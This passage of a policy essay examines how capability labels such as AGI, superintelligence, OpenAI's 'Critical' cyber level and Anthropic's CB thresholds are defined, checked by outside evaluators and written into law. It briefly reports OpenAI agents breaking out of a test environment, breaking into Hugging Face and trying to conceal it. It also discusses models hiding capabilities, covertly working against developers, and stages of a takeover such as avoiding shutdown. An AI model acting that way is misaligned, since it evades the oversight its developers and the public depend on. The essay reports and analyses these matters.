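| 2023 agreement, as reported | systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board | the same |
| October 2025 | a contractual definition, unpublished | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods (until 2030 at the latest) and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments |
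| April 2026 | none | nobody | nothing |

When Brockman hinted in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might come to mark the creation of AGI, OpenAI no longer had anything to gain from Microsoft by declaring AGI, but the suggestion could still attract customers and investors. ARC Prize, which had no model to sell, refused to call Astra an AGI.

### Superintelligence as a goal and a company name

Several companies use "superintelligence" for something they hope to build, and their definitions differ more than the shared word suggests.

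Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors in July 2025 that the company defines superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". That is stricter than Bostrom's definition, which covers "virtually all" domains. The same week, Zuckerberg published a letter promising everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them pursue their goals and be better friends. An assistant could do that without surpassing anyone's intelligence, so it is unclear from the name Meta Superintelligence Labs which kind of system the division is building.

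Microsoft formed its own superintelligence team in November 2025, soon after the new contract let it pursue AGI alone. The team's head, Mustafa Suleyman, describes the goal as "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people. This description mostly covers the system's purpose and limits, so it gives testers little help in deciding how capable the system must be.

Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, announced that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The announcement didn't define the term. Investors reportedly valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025, before it had released anything.

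OpenAI described superintelligence in 2023 as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", so its definition is at least as vague as that of AGI. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defined in a 2024 essay as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. His definition is more specific because it compares the system with a group of people, but it doesn't include a test.

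#### "Superintelligence is arriving"

On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He argued that models are already intelligent enough to greatly surpass humanity in every field and lack only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation".

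Wang's main evidence was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpoge said on 20 November that he had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. According to Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, the proof has passed several important computer checks, and *Scientific American* reported that independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid. Wang reasons that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than proving the hypothesis, so models will be able to automate that research.

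The proof is impressive evidence about ability in mathematics, though a person and a model produced it together. It is weaker evidence about AI research, which also takes judgement, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested showed little of that. Wang's distinction between intelligence and know-how also matters for the label. A model that doesn't know how to run a hospital won't outperform the best hospital managers, so it doesn't yet meet Bostrom's definition in that field, whatever the reason for the gap. "Arriving" is a forecast, so it doesn't imply that the gaps have closed.

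Elon Musk was less careful about timing, calling the proof another "mind-blowing thing achieved by super intelligence" in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). His claim is trivially true in the US government's sense of the term, but in the research sense it needs evidence from many other fields.

Eight days after Wang's post, Altman and Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such an agreement would need a way to measure the steps. Otherwise two companies could accept the same limit and disagree about whether either had passed it.

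### How Astra came to be "Critical"

Some labels have a written trigger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company policy first published in 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and requires safeguards when a model reaches them. In cybersecurity the levels are High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can do either of these things:

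- find and develop working "zero-day" exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human intervention. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.
- devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model Astra had reached the Critical capability level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. By 1 September it had enough evidence to apply that label, which it had never given to a model before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence.

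Astra first scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built a browser attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a web file, and it combined several operating system flaws to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

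The criterion still left a good deal to judgement. The published examples cover one browser and one operating system, and "many" critical systems presumably means more than two. OpenAI had to decide whether success on those two showed that Astra could do the same to, for example, a power station's control software. It also had to decide how much help from the experts was compatible with "without human intervention". Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews such evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

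The label had practical consequences. In August OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and started monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it acted as an agent. It also paused some training for two weeks and kept a larger run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the added urgency to both the evidence about Astra and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The pauses therefore can't be attributed to the label alone.

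OpenAI still began releasing Astra two days after labeling it "Critical", having decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It initially restricted the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. About one in twelve requests still got past Astra, though OpenAI has other layers of protection. OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

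Because the label delayed Astra and made it less convenient to use, OpenAI had less reason to exaggerate than it would with "AGI". It still had some reason to, since companies that defend computer networks may want the model that is best at attacking them. The makers of the affected software can confirm whether the two unreported flaws are real, but they can't tell from the flaws how much help Astra had in finding them.

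### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. According to its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

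A company can treat a model as having a capability without proof, which is cautious because unneeded protection does far less harm than missing protection would. The CB-2 verdict is harder to justify because it is about what a model can't do. For Claude Mythos 5.1, another recent model, Anthropic relied mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to get useful help from the model. It failed to give expert-level ideas, sound strategic judgement or technical advice with the right degree of confidence. This finding depends on someone's judgement of what counts as expert-level, and people with more time or better prompts might have got more out of the model.

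The wording of CB-2 has also changed, in what Anthropic calls a clarification. ConductAtlas, which records changes in company terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the earlier version described a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new version requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. If a model tripled a competent team's speed but the team still needed a leading specialist, the model would plausibly have met the earlier description but wouldn't meet the new one.

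This account draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May. Twelve days later, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, though it called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That judgement would have been harder to defend under the threshold's earlier wording. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but it is reasonable to ask why a company rewrites a threshold when its models are close to it.

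Anthropic has changed its commitments before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that the company had promised to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without defining the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. The company replied that the promise came from an outdated version of its policy, and that the current version defined capability thresholds for the fourth level.

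Those who can block a major step at Anthropic are its chief executive, chief science officer, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board's members. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that the company can change the policy at any time and concludes that the system depends mainly on trust.

### What outside evaluators have been able to check

METR has probably seen more of the evidence behind company risk claims than any other outside group, and its reviews show how access affects what it can conclude. In May 2026, METR published a review (METR, 2026) of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR originally judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on evidence the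 public couldn't see, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with the company, but most readers had to decide whom to trust without seeing it.

In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, largely because of AI. It based the estimate on about 11 weeks of studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees between August and October, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

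The estimate bears on another of Anthropic's thresholds, for "dramatic" acceleration of AI research. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 did not cross it. In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the new report and Anthropic's policy, the company already seemed to have crossed it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Both may be right, because METR also saw data from newer, unreleased models. But people can still disagree about whether a written threshold has been crossed when its key word is "dramatic".

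Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, including the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also promises a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its own policy.

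Other companies also control what METR can publish. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) opens with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and then approved which private information it could disclose. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for this work but accepts access and free use of models. A company can therefore refuse access for future evaluations.

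#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

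| Organisation | What it will examine | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | covers only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | can't publish results about internal-only models |
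| Goodfire | what happens inside models during training | reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its researchers will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from them, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something important that an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

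Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) carries the NPR report.

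The critics are right about the access, since employees don't normally need approval to talk to a colleague. But the evaluators will see training data and unreleased models that outsiders couldn't study from a public release. None of the four projects will decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, let alone whether it is AGI.

Rival companies could also check each other's claims, because they have the expertise and no reason to flatter a competitor. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies negotiated a deal to test each other's models and got as far as drafting contracts before dropping it.

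### Penalties for overstating what AI can do

US regulators can punish a company that makes false claims about its AI. In March 2024 the SEC fined the investment adviser Delphia $225,000 for claiming that its AI used clients' personal data to help choose investments, when it had not built that capability. Delphia settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Trump expects the same agency to make the term "Super Intelligence" mandatory.

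The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, brought a case against DoNotPay over a claim of human-level ability. The company had advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, it had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and a final order in 2025 forbids it to claim, without evidence, that its service performs like a human professional.

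Both companies made claims specific enough to be false. A company that merely calls its model "superintelligent" would be harder to punish, because US courts often treat vague praise as "puffery" that no reasonable buyer relies on. If the company instead told investors that the model outperformed 90% of lawyers on a named exam, a regulator could ask to see the results. The fines were also small enough that they would hardly affect a company the size of OpenAI, though they may hurt a start-up. Investors' lawsuits could cost far more, and Anthropic has more reason to be careful because it was preparing in November to sell shares to the public.

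These cases concern exaggeration. If a company instead understates its model's capabilities to stay below a safety threshold, customers who wanted a capable product have little to complain about, and regulators may never find out.

### Should developers judge their own models?

One argument for letting developers judge their own models is that they have more access. They can test a model while it is still in training, read its full reasoning, and search the training data for test answers. They can also spend far more than most outsiders on getting the model's best performance. OpenAI warned about Astra's cyber abilities almost four weeks before releasing it, when nobody outside the company could have run the tests without its permission. In an account of its work with outside testers, OpenAI describes their evaluations as a supplement to the ones its framework requires.

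The case against letting companies judge their own models is that they have a stake in every verdict. "Superintelligence" attracts investors and staff, so a company may be tempted to use the word too soon. It may also be tempted to apply a label like "Critical" or CB-2 too late, because those labels bring delays and expensive safeguards. Developers also write the thresholds and can revise them after seeing early results. Even honest people who have spent a year on a model may read ambiguous evidence in the way that lets them release it.

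A developer could test its own model and let an outside body set the pass mark beforehand and judge the results. The October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft came close to this, since OpenAI would declare AGI and a panel would verify it. Microsoft could insist on a check because it had a contract and would have lost exclusive rights if OpenAI declared AGI too early. If a developer wrongly decides that its model can't help build a new weapon, the people put at risk have no contract that would let them insist on a check.

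## Writing a capability label into law

A law can force a developer to accept an outside check. But lawmakers first have to define which systems the law covers, because a court can't fine or jail anyone for building something the law doesn't identify. US and European lawmakers have tried describing the capability in words, measuring the computing power used to train a model, and leaving the decision to a government test.

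### A ban on artificial superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, the day after Trump told the United Nations about the new name for AI, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that permanently dissolves a company. The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, a separate category, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules.

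*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system that meets either description would be illegal.

The sponsors had announced the bill on 3 September without releasing its full text, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted, and their descriptions of it varied. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes the original statement from Sanders's office. Sanders and Casar used a second wording in their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and a third in their 23 September press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation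 to Create New Federal Agency*.

| Description | Compared with people, the system must | Across |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, 3 September | "surpass human intelligence" | not stated |
| One-page summary | "match or exceed" their performance | "a broad range of domains or tasks" |
| Press release, 23 September | exceed their performance | "most domains" |
| Bill text, as Stan reports it | beat their performance | most domains or tasks |

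Gizmodo and MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September, but his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* called it "forthcoming" that day. Anyone relying on the early coverage may therefore have the wrong definition in mind.

### What the two wordings would ban

The wording matters because, under the one-page summary, a prosecutor would have a good case that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is already illegal. Astra solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, built working attacks on a well-protected browser, and beat the typical successful player on most levels of ARC-AGI-3 when it had OpenAI's memory features. Mathematics, cybersecurity and unfamiliar games are arguably "a broad range", and Astra at least matches most people in all three.

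OpenAI would have a good defence under the press release's wording, because the prosecutor would have to show that Astra exceeds people in most domains. There is no agreed list of domains, and the evidence from real work is much less impressive than the benchmark scores. Even the later GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

Neither wording specifies which people to compare the system with. Suppose a government agency divided mental work into 40 domains and tested a model in all of them. The results below are invented.

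| Compared with | Better | About equal | Worse | "Match or exceed" across "a broad range" | "Exceeds" across "most domains" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| typical adults | 27 | 6 | 7 | banned, 33 of 40 | banned, 27 of 40 |
| working professionals in each domain | 14 | 8 | 18 | banned, 22 of 40 | legal, 14 of 40 |
| the best person in each domain | 3 | 1 | 36 | unclear, 4 of 40 | legal, 3 of 40 |

Every row describes the same model. Its developer is a criminal under both wordings if the comparison is with typical adults, but under only one if the comparison is with working professionals.

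The bill's phrase "domains or tasks" also leaves open which of the two to count. A domain such as arithmetic contains an unlimited number of tasks, so a system might beat people at most tasks on a long list while covering only a few domains.

Both wordings would also ban systems much less capable than what researchers mean by superintelligence, because neither requires a system to greatly exceed people or to beat the best of them. A system at about the median human level, which Genewein and colleagues would call an AGI, would probably be banned under the one-page summary's definition, and a slightly better one would be banned under the press release's.

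### The argument for a low bar

The definition in the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is much closer to the research meaning: systems that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement calls for a ban on developing such systems until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 850 people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had signed it by the time of early coverage, according to Ammon News' *Wozniak, Branson, and Hundreds Urge Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*.

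In March, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) released a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres that quotes the Statement's call for a prohibition. His September bill sets a much lower threshold than the Statement, so someone could sign the Statement and still reasonably oppose the bill.

A lower bar makes sense if the sponsors are right that people couldn't control a superintelligence, because a ban that took effect only when a system demonstrably outperformed everyone at everything would come too late. Some people at the companies the ban would restrict support it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes a statement supporting a ban from Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself.

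But a safety margin works only if people can tell where it begins. A speed limit of 50 is set below the speed at which cars leave the road, and drivers can check their speed on the dashboard. Developers have no comparable way to measure how many domains a model exceeds people in.

The ban might also be challenged in court, because US judges can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that applied to crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", partly because judges had to imagine a typical version of a crime instead of looking at what the defendant had done. The Court did not object to applying a loose standard to real conduct.

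Sanders and Casar could argue that their ban concerns a real system, which experts can examine. That argument is weaker if the final text keeps the one-page summary's wording, which also covers any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. A court would then have to judge a modified version that may not exist. Changing the memory software was enough to bring Astra close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. If such a change counts as an easy modification, a developer could break the law because of software that somebody else wrote later.

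### Could a test show that a system can disempower humanity?

The other half of the bill's definition doesn't depend on how many domains a system masters. A program that could design an unstoppable virus and arrange its release might qualify even if it wrote poorly. Bostrom would not call that program a superintelligence, but the case for banning it would be at least as strong.

The wording changes here too, from "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" in the one-page summary to only overthrowing it in the press release. The omission matters because a campaign of convincing lies can undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it.

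Nobody can test the whole capability directly, because the only conclusive result would be a catastrophe. Testers can measure parts of it separately, such as the ability to break into computers, help with weapons, copy itself to other machines or avoid being shut down. They can also run a simulation, but it would have to predict how governments, armies and billions of people would react to something that has never happened.

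Combining the parts is the hard step. Suppose a takeover required five stages and a model had a 60% chance of completing each, regardless of how the earlier ones went. It would complete all five about 8% of the time. Most people would consider an 8% chance of losing control of the world intolerable, but the reported definition doesn't specify a probability, so it doesn't settle whether such a model is "able" to carry out the plan.

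A failed test wouldn't prove that a model lacks the capability either, because the model might do better with other tools or hide what it can do. The July attack on Hugging Face, which Sanders cited when he announced the bill, shows that OpenAI's agents could break out of a test environment and try to conceal what they were doing. That is relevant, but it doesn't come close to showing that they could overthrow a government.

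The bill's "superintelligence precursor characteristics" are easier to test. Roll Call lists three: deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It reports that the bill bans systems with such characteristics. Stan, drawing on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, instead describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for.

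The difference could matter more than the definition of superintelligence. Anthropic already treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons. If that ability is enough for a ban, the model might be illegal no matter how few domains it has mastered. If the ability is a warning sign, the new department would presumably monitor Opus 5 and supervise the ability's removal, a task the press release assigns to the department.

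### A definition that triggers a study

A year earlier, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Their bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be changed to have, all of these characteristics:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
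- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify or improve itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

Some of the language is so similar that Sanders and Casar probably borrowed it, but the bills apply different tests. A highly capable system that needs new instructions every ten minutes is not a superintelligence under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because it lacks the required autonomy, but beating people in most domains would be enough under the Sanders-Casar bill. The third characteristic in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill excludes less than it seems to, because "potentially" and "plausibly" make it cover almost any system that can write software.

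The label also has much less legal effect in the earlier bill, where no duty or fine depends on whether a system is a superintelligence. The duties apply to anyone who develops an "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The developer would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and the model's parameters on request. Anyone who refused, or who released such a system without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day.

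The testing programme would help Congress work out whether AI could reach superintelligence, and would propose ways to prevent or manage it, including nationalisation. A vague definition does little harm there, because two officials who disagree about whether a model exceeds people in most domains can both put their reasons in the report, and no one faces prison over the disagreement.

MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, supports the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), mainly because it would let the government see what is happening inside AI companies. The bill's obvious weakness is that a developer could hand over everything and still deploy a system the testers considered a superintelligence, unless Congress passed another law first.

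### Computing power as a substitute

The 10^26 figure lets the senators avoid judging capability at all when they decide who has duties. It belongs to a family of thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform while training a model. Developers can estimate it in advance with a rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

- $C$ is the number of operations.
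- $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That exceeds the EU threshold but is about an eighth of California's.

| Law or bill | Threshold | Legal name | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
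| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 | general-purpose model "with systemic risk" | test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 or more | advanced AI | stop until the new department sets rules |
| California's SB 53 | more than 10^26 | frontier model | publish information about the model, report critical safety incidents |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | more than 10^26 | advanced artificial intelligence system | join the federal testing programme |

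California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, adds a revenue condition. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

#### How the EU procedure works

The EU AI Act treats computing power as evidence of capability, and lets both the developer and the regulator argue that the evidence is misleading. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The procedure has several steps:

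1. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.
2. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross it.
3. The developer may try to rebut the presumption by arguing, in the same notification, that this particular model is an exception and doesn't pose systemic risks.
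4. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model keeps its classification and the duties apply.
5. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it considers such things as benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users.
6. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

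Suppose a company uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations on a training run that goes badly, and the model performs no better than one from three years earlier. The company still has to notify the Commission, but the poor benchmark results could help it rebut the presumption. Now suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations rivals the best in the world. No presumption applies, so the Commission has to notice the model and designate it.

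Unlike either US bill, the EU definition doesn't compare models with people. If every leading model were mediocre, the best of them would still count as having high-impact capabilities. Omitting the comparison avoids having to choose a human baseline, but the label then can't support a claim that a model is human-level, let alone superintelligent.

#### How the number drifts

The case for a compute threshold is mostly practical. A developer knows before training starts which duties will apply, and a regulator can check the number against hardware records and electricity bills. The threshold also exempts small companies, because training at this scale costs many millions of dollars. Two honest engineers with the same records should get roughly the same answer, but they might well disagree about whether a system meets a definition that depends on the phrase "most domains".

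But the relationship between computing power and ability keeps changing. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, if a model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, an equally capable model two years later would take only about 1.5 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold.

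Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which transfers some of the ability with much less computing. And a model can become more capable after training if it uses more computing when it answers or has better supporting software. The extra computing that raised o3's score on ARC-AGI-1, for example, doesn't count as training.

A threshold of 10^25 operations can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies will train ordinary models above it, and regulators will spend time on models that nobody worries about. The US ban on assault weapons from 1994 to 2004 had a similar weakness. It identified many rifles partly by features such as bayonet mounts, so manufacturers removed those features and sold much the same rifles.

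Lawmakers expected some of this and provided ways to update the definitions. The European Commission can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California's technology department will recommend changes every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, which would take effect only after Congress enacted it.

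### A classified government test

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", in June 2026, almost four months before the order that renamed AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order directs agencies to strengthen government computer systems against AI-enabled threats. For the most capable models, the order relies on a test of what they can do.

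The test measures cyber capabilities, such as the ability to attack computer systems, and the result determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the officials responsible for developing the test are the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They must consult NIST and the White House, including Kratsios, who is also responsible for proposing the new legal definition of Super Intelligence. The agencies also set the score at which a model is covered, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

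The NSA director decides whether each model is covered, in collaboration with other cybersecurity officials (eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*). Participation is voluntary. A developer that takes part can ask whether its unreleased model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* adds that the government can help choose "trusted partners", who also get the model early to improve their defences.

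The order rules out mandatory licences or permits. But WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) warns that government purchasing may put pressure on developers, since a company that wants federal contracts may not feel free to refuse.

#### What outsiders can and can't check

The order is public, so anyone can see which agencies are responsible and what a designation leads to. But the benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't answer most of the questions they should ask about any benchmark, such as which tasks are in it, what tools the model gets, how many attempts it has and what score makes a model "covered".

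The agencies had 60 days to finish the benchmark and the voluntary programme, so the deadline fell in August. It is unclear whether they met it, or whether the NSA has designated any model since. Silence could mean a missed deadline, a finished test that no model has passed, or a long secret list of designated models. The public label for Astra, "Critical", came from OpenAI's own framework. If the government classified the model differently, the public might never find out.

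The agencies have good reasons to keep the tasks secret. Developers could train on published tasks, and the tasks may also reveal weaknesses in real systems or what the NSA knows about attacking them. Experts at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the order, and one credited it with starting to build the institutions the government will need as models improve. A test of actual attacks is also better evidence of danger than the number of operations used in training.

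But secrecy makes mistakes hard to find. OpenAI could find the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified because the problems were public. A classified benchmark might contain as many errors, and only people with security clearances could look for them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* contrasts this classified approach with the public standards and company commitments that had dominated the debate. The NSA also spies on foreign computer networks, so it may not be a neutral judge of models that are good at breaking into them.

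The government could reduce the problem without revealing the test. It could let cleared experts from outside the agencies audit the tasks, publish old tasks after replacing them, or tell Congress how often repeated runs of the same model lead to different verdicts.

Even a perfect cyber benchmark would not measure general ability. Suppose there are two hypothetical models. Model A took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and is good at most tasks but poor at hacking. Model B took only 5 × 10^24 operations and is an exceptional hacker.

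| Legal name | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model with systemic risk | presumed | only if the Commission designates it |
| California: frontier model | yes | no |
| Order 14409: covered frontier model | probably not | probably |
| Sanders-Casar bill: advanced AI | yes | no |
| Order 14434: Super Intelligence | yes | yes |

The second and third rows define "frontier model" differently, and the two models' classifications are reversed between them. A company could truthfully tell California that model B is not a frontier model and tell the NSA that it probably is one.

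### One word for all AI and for what a bill would ban

The name in the last row causes a different problem. Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", which by his own account of the new name means AI in general. The next day Casar warned that superintelligence could kill countless people and added that Trump "says he wants to encourage it". Common Dreams reports both remarks. Casar's reply was fair to the word Trump had used, but it didn't show that Trump wanted machines that surpass humanity, and Trump may well not have been thinking about them.

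In an Associated Press interview in the Los Angeles Times, Sanders asked whether people really want to develop "a super intelligence" that could escape their control. As printed there, the term for what he wants to ban is also the name of something federal agencies now say they use to answer letters.

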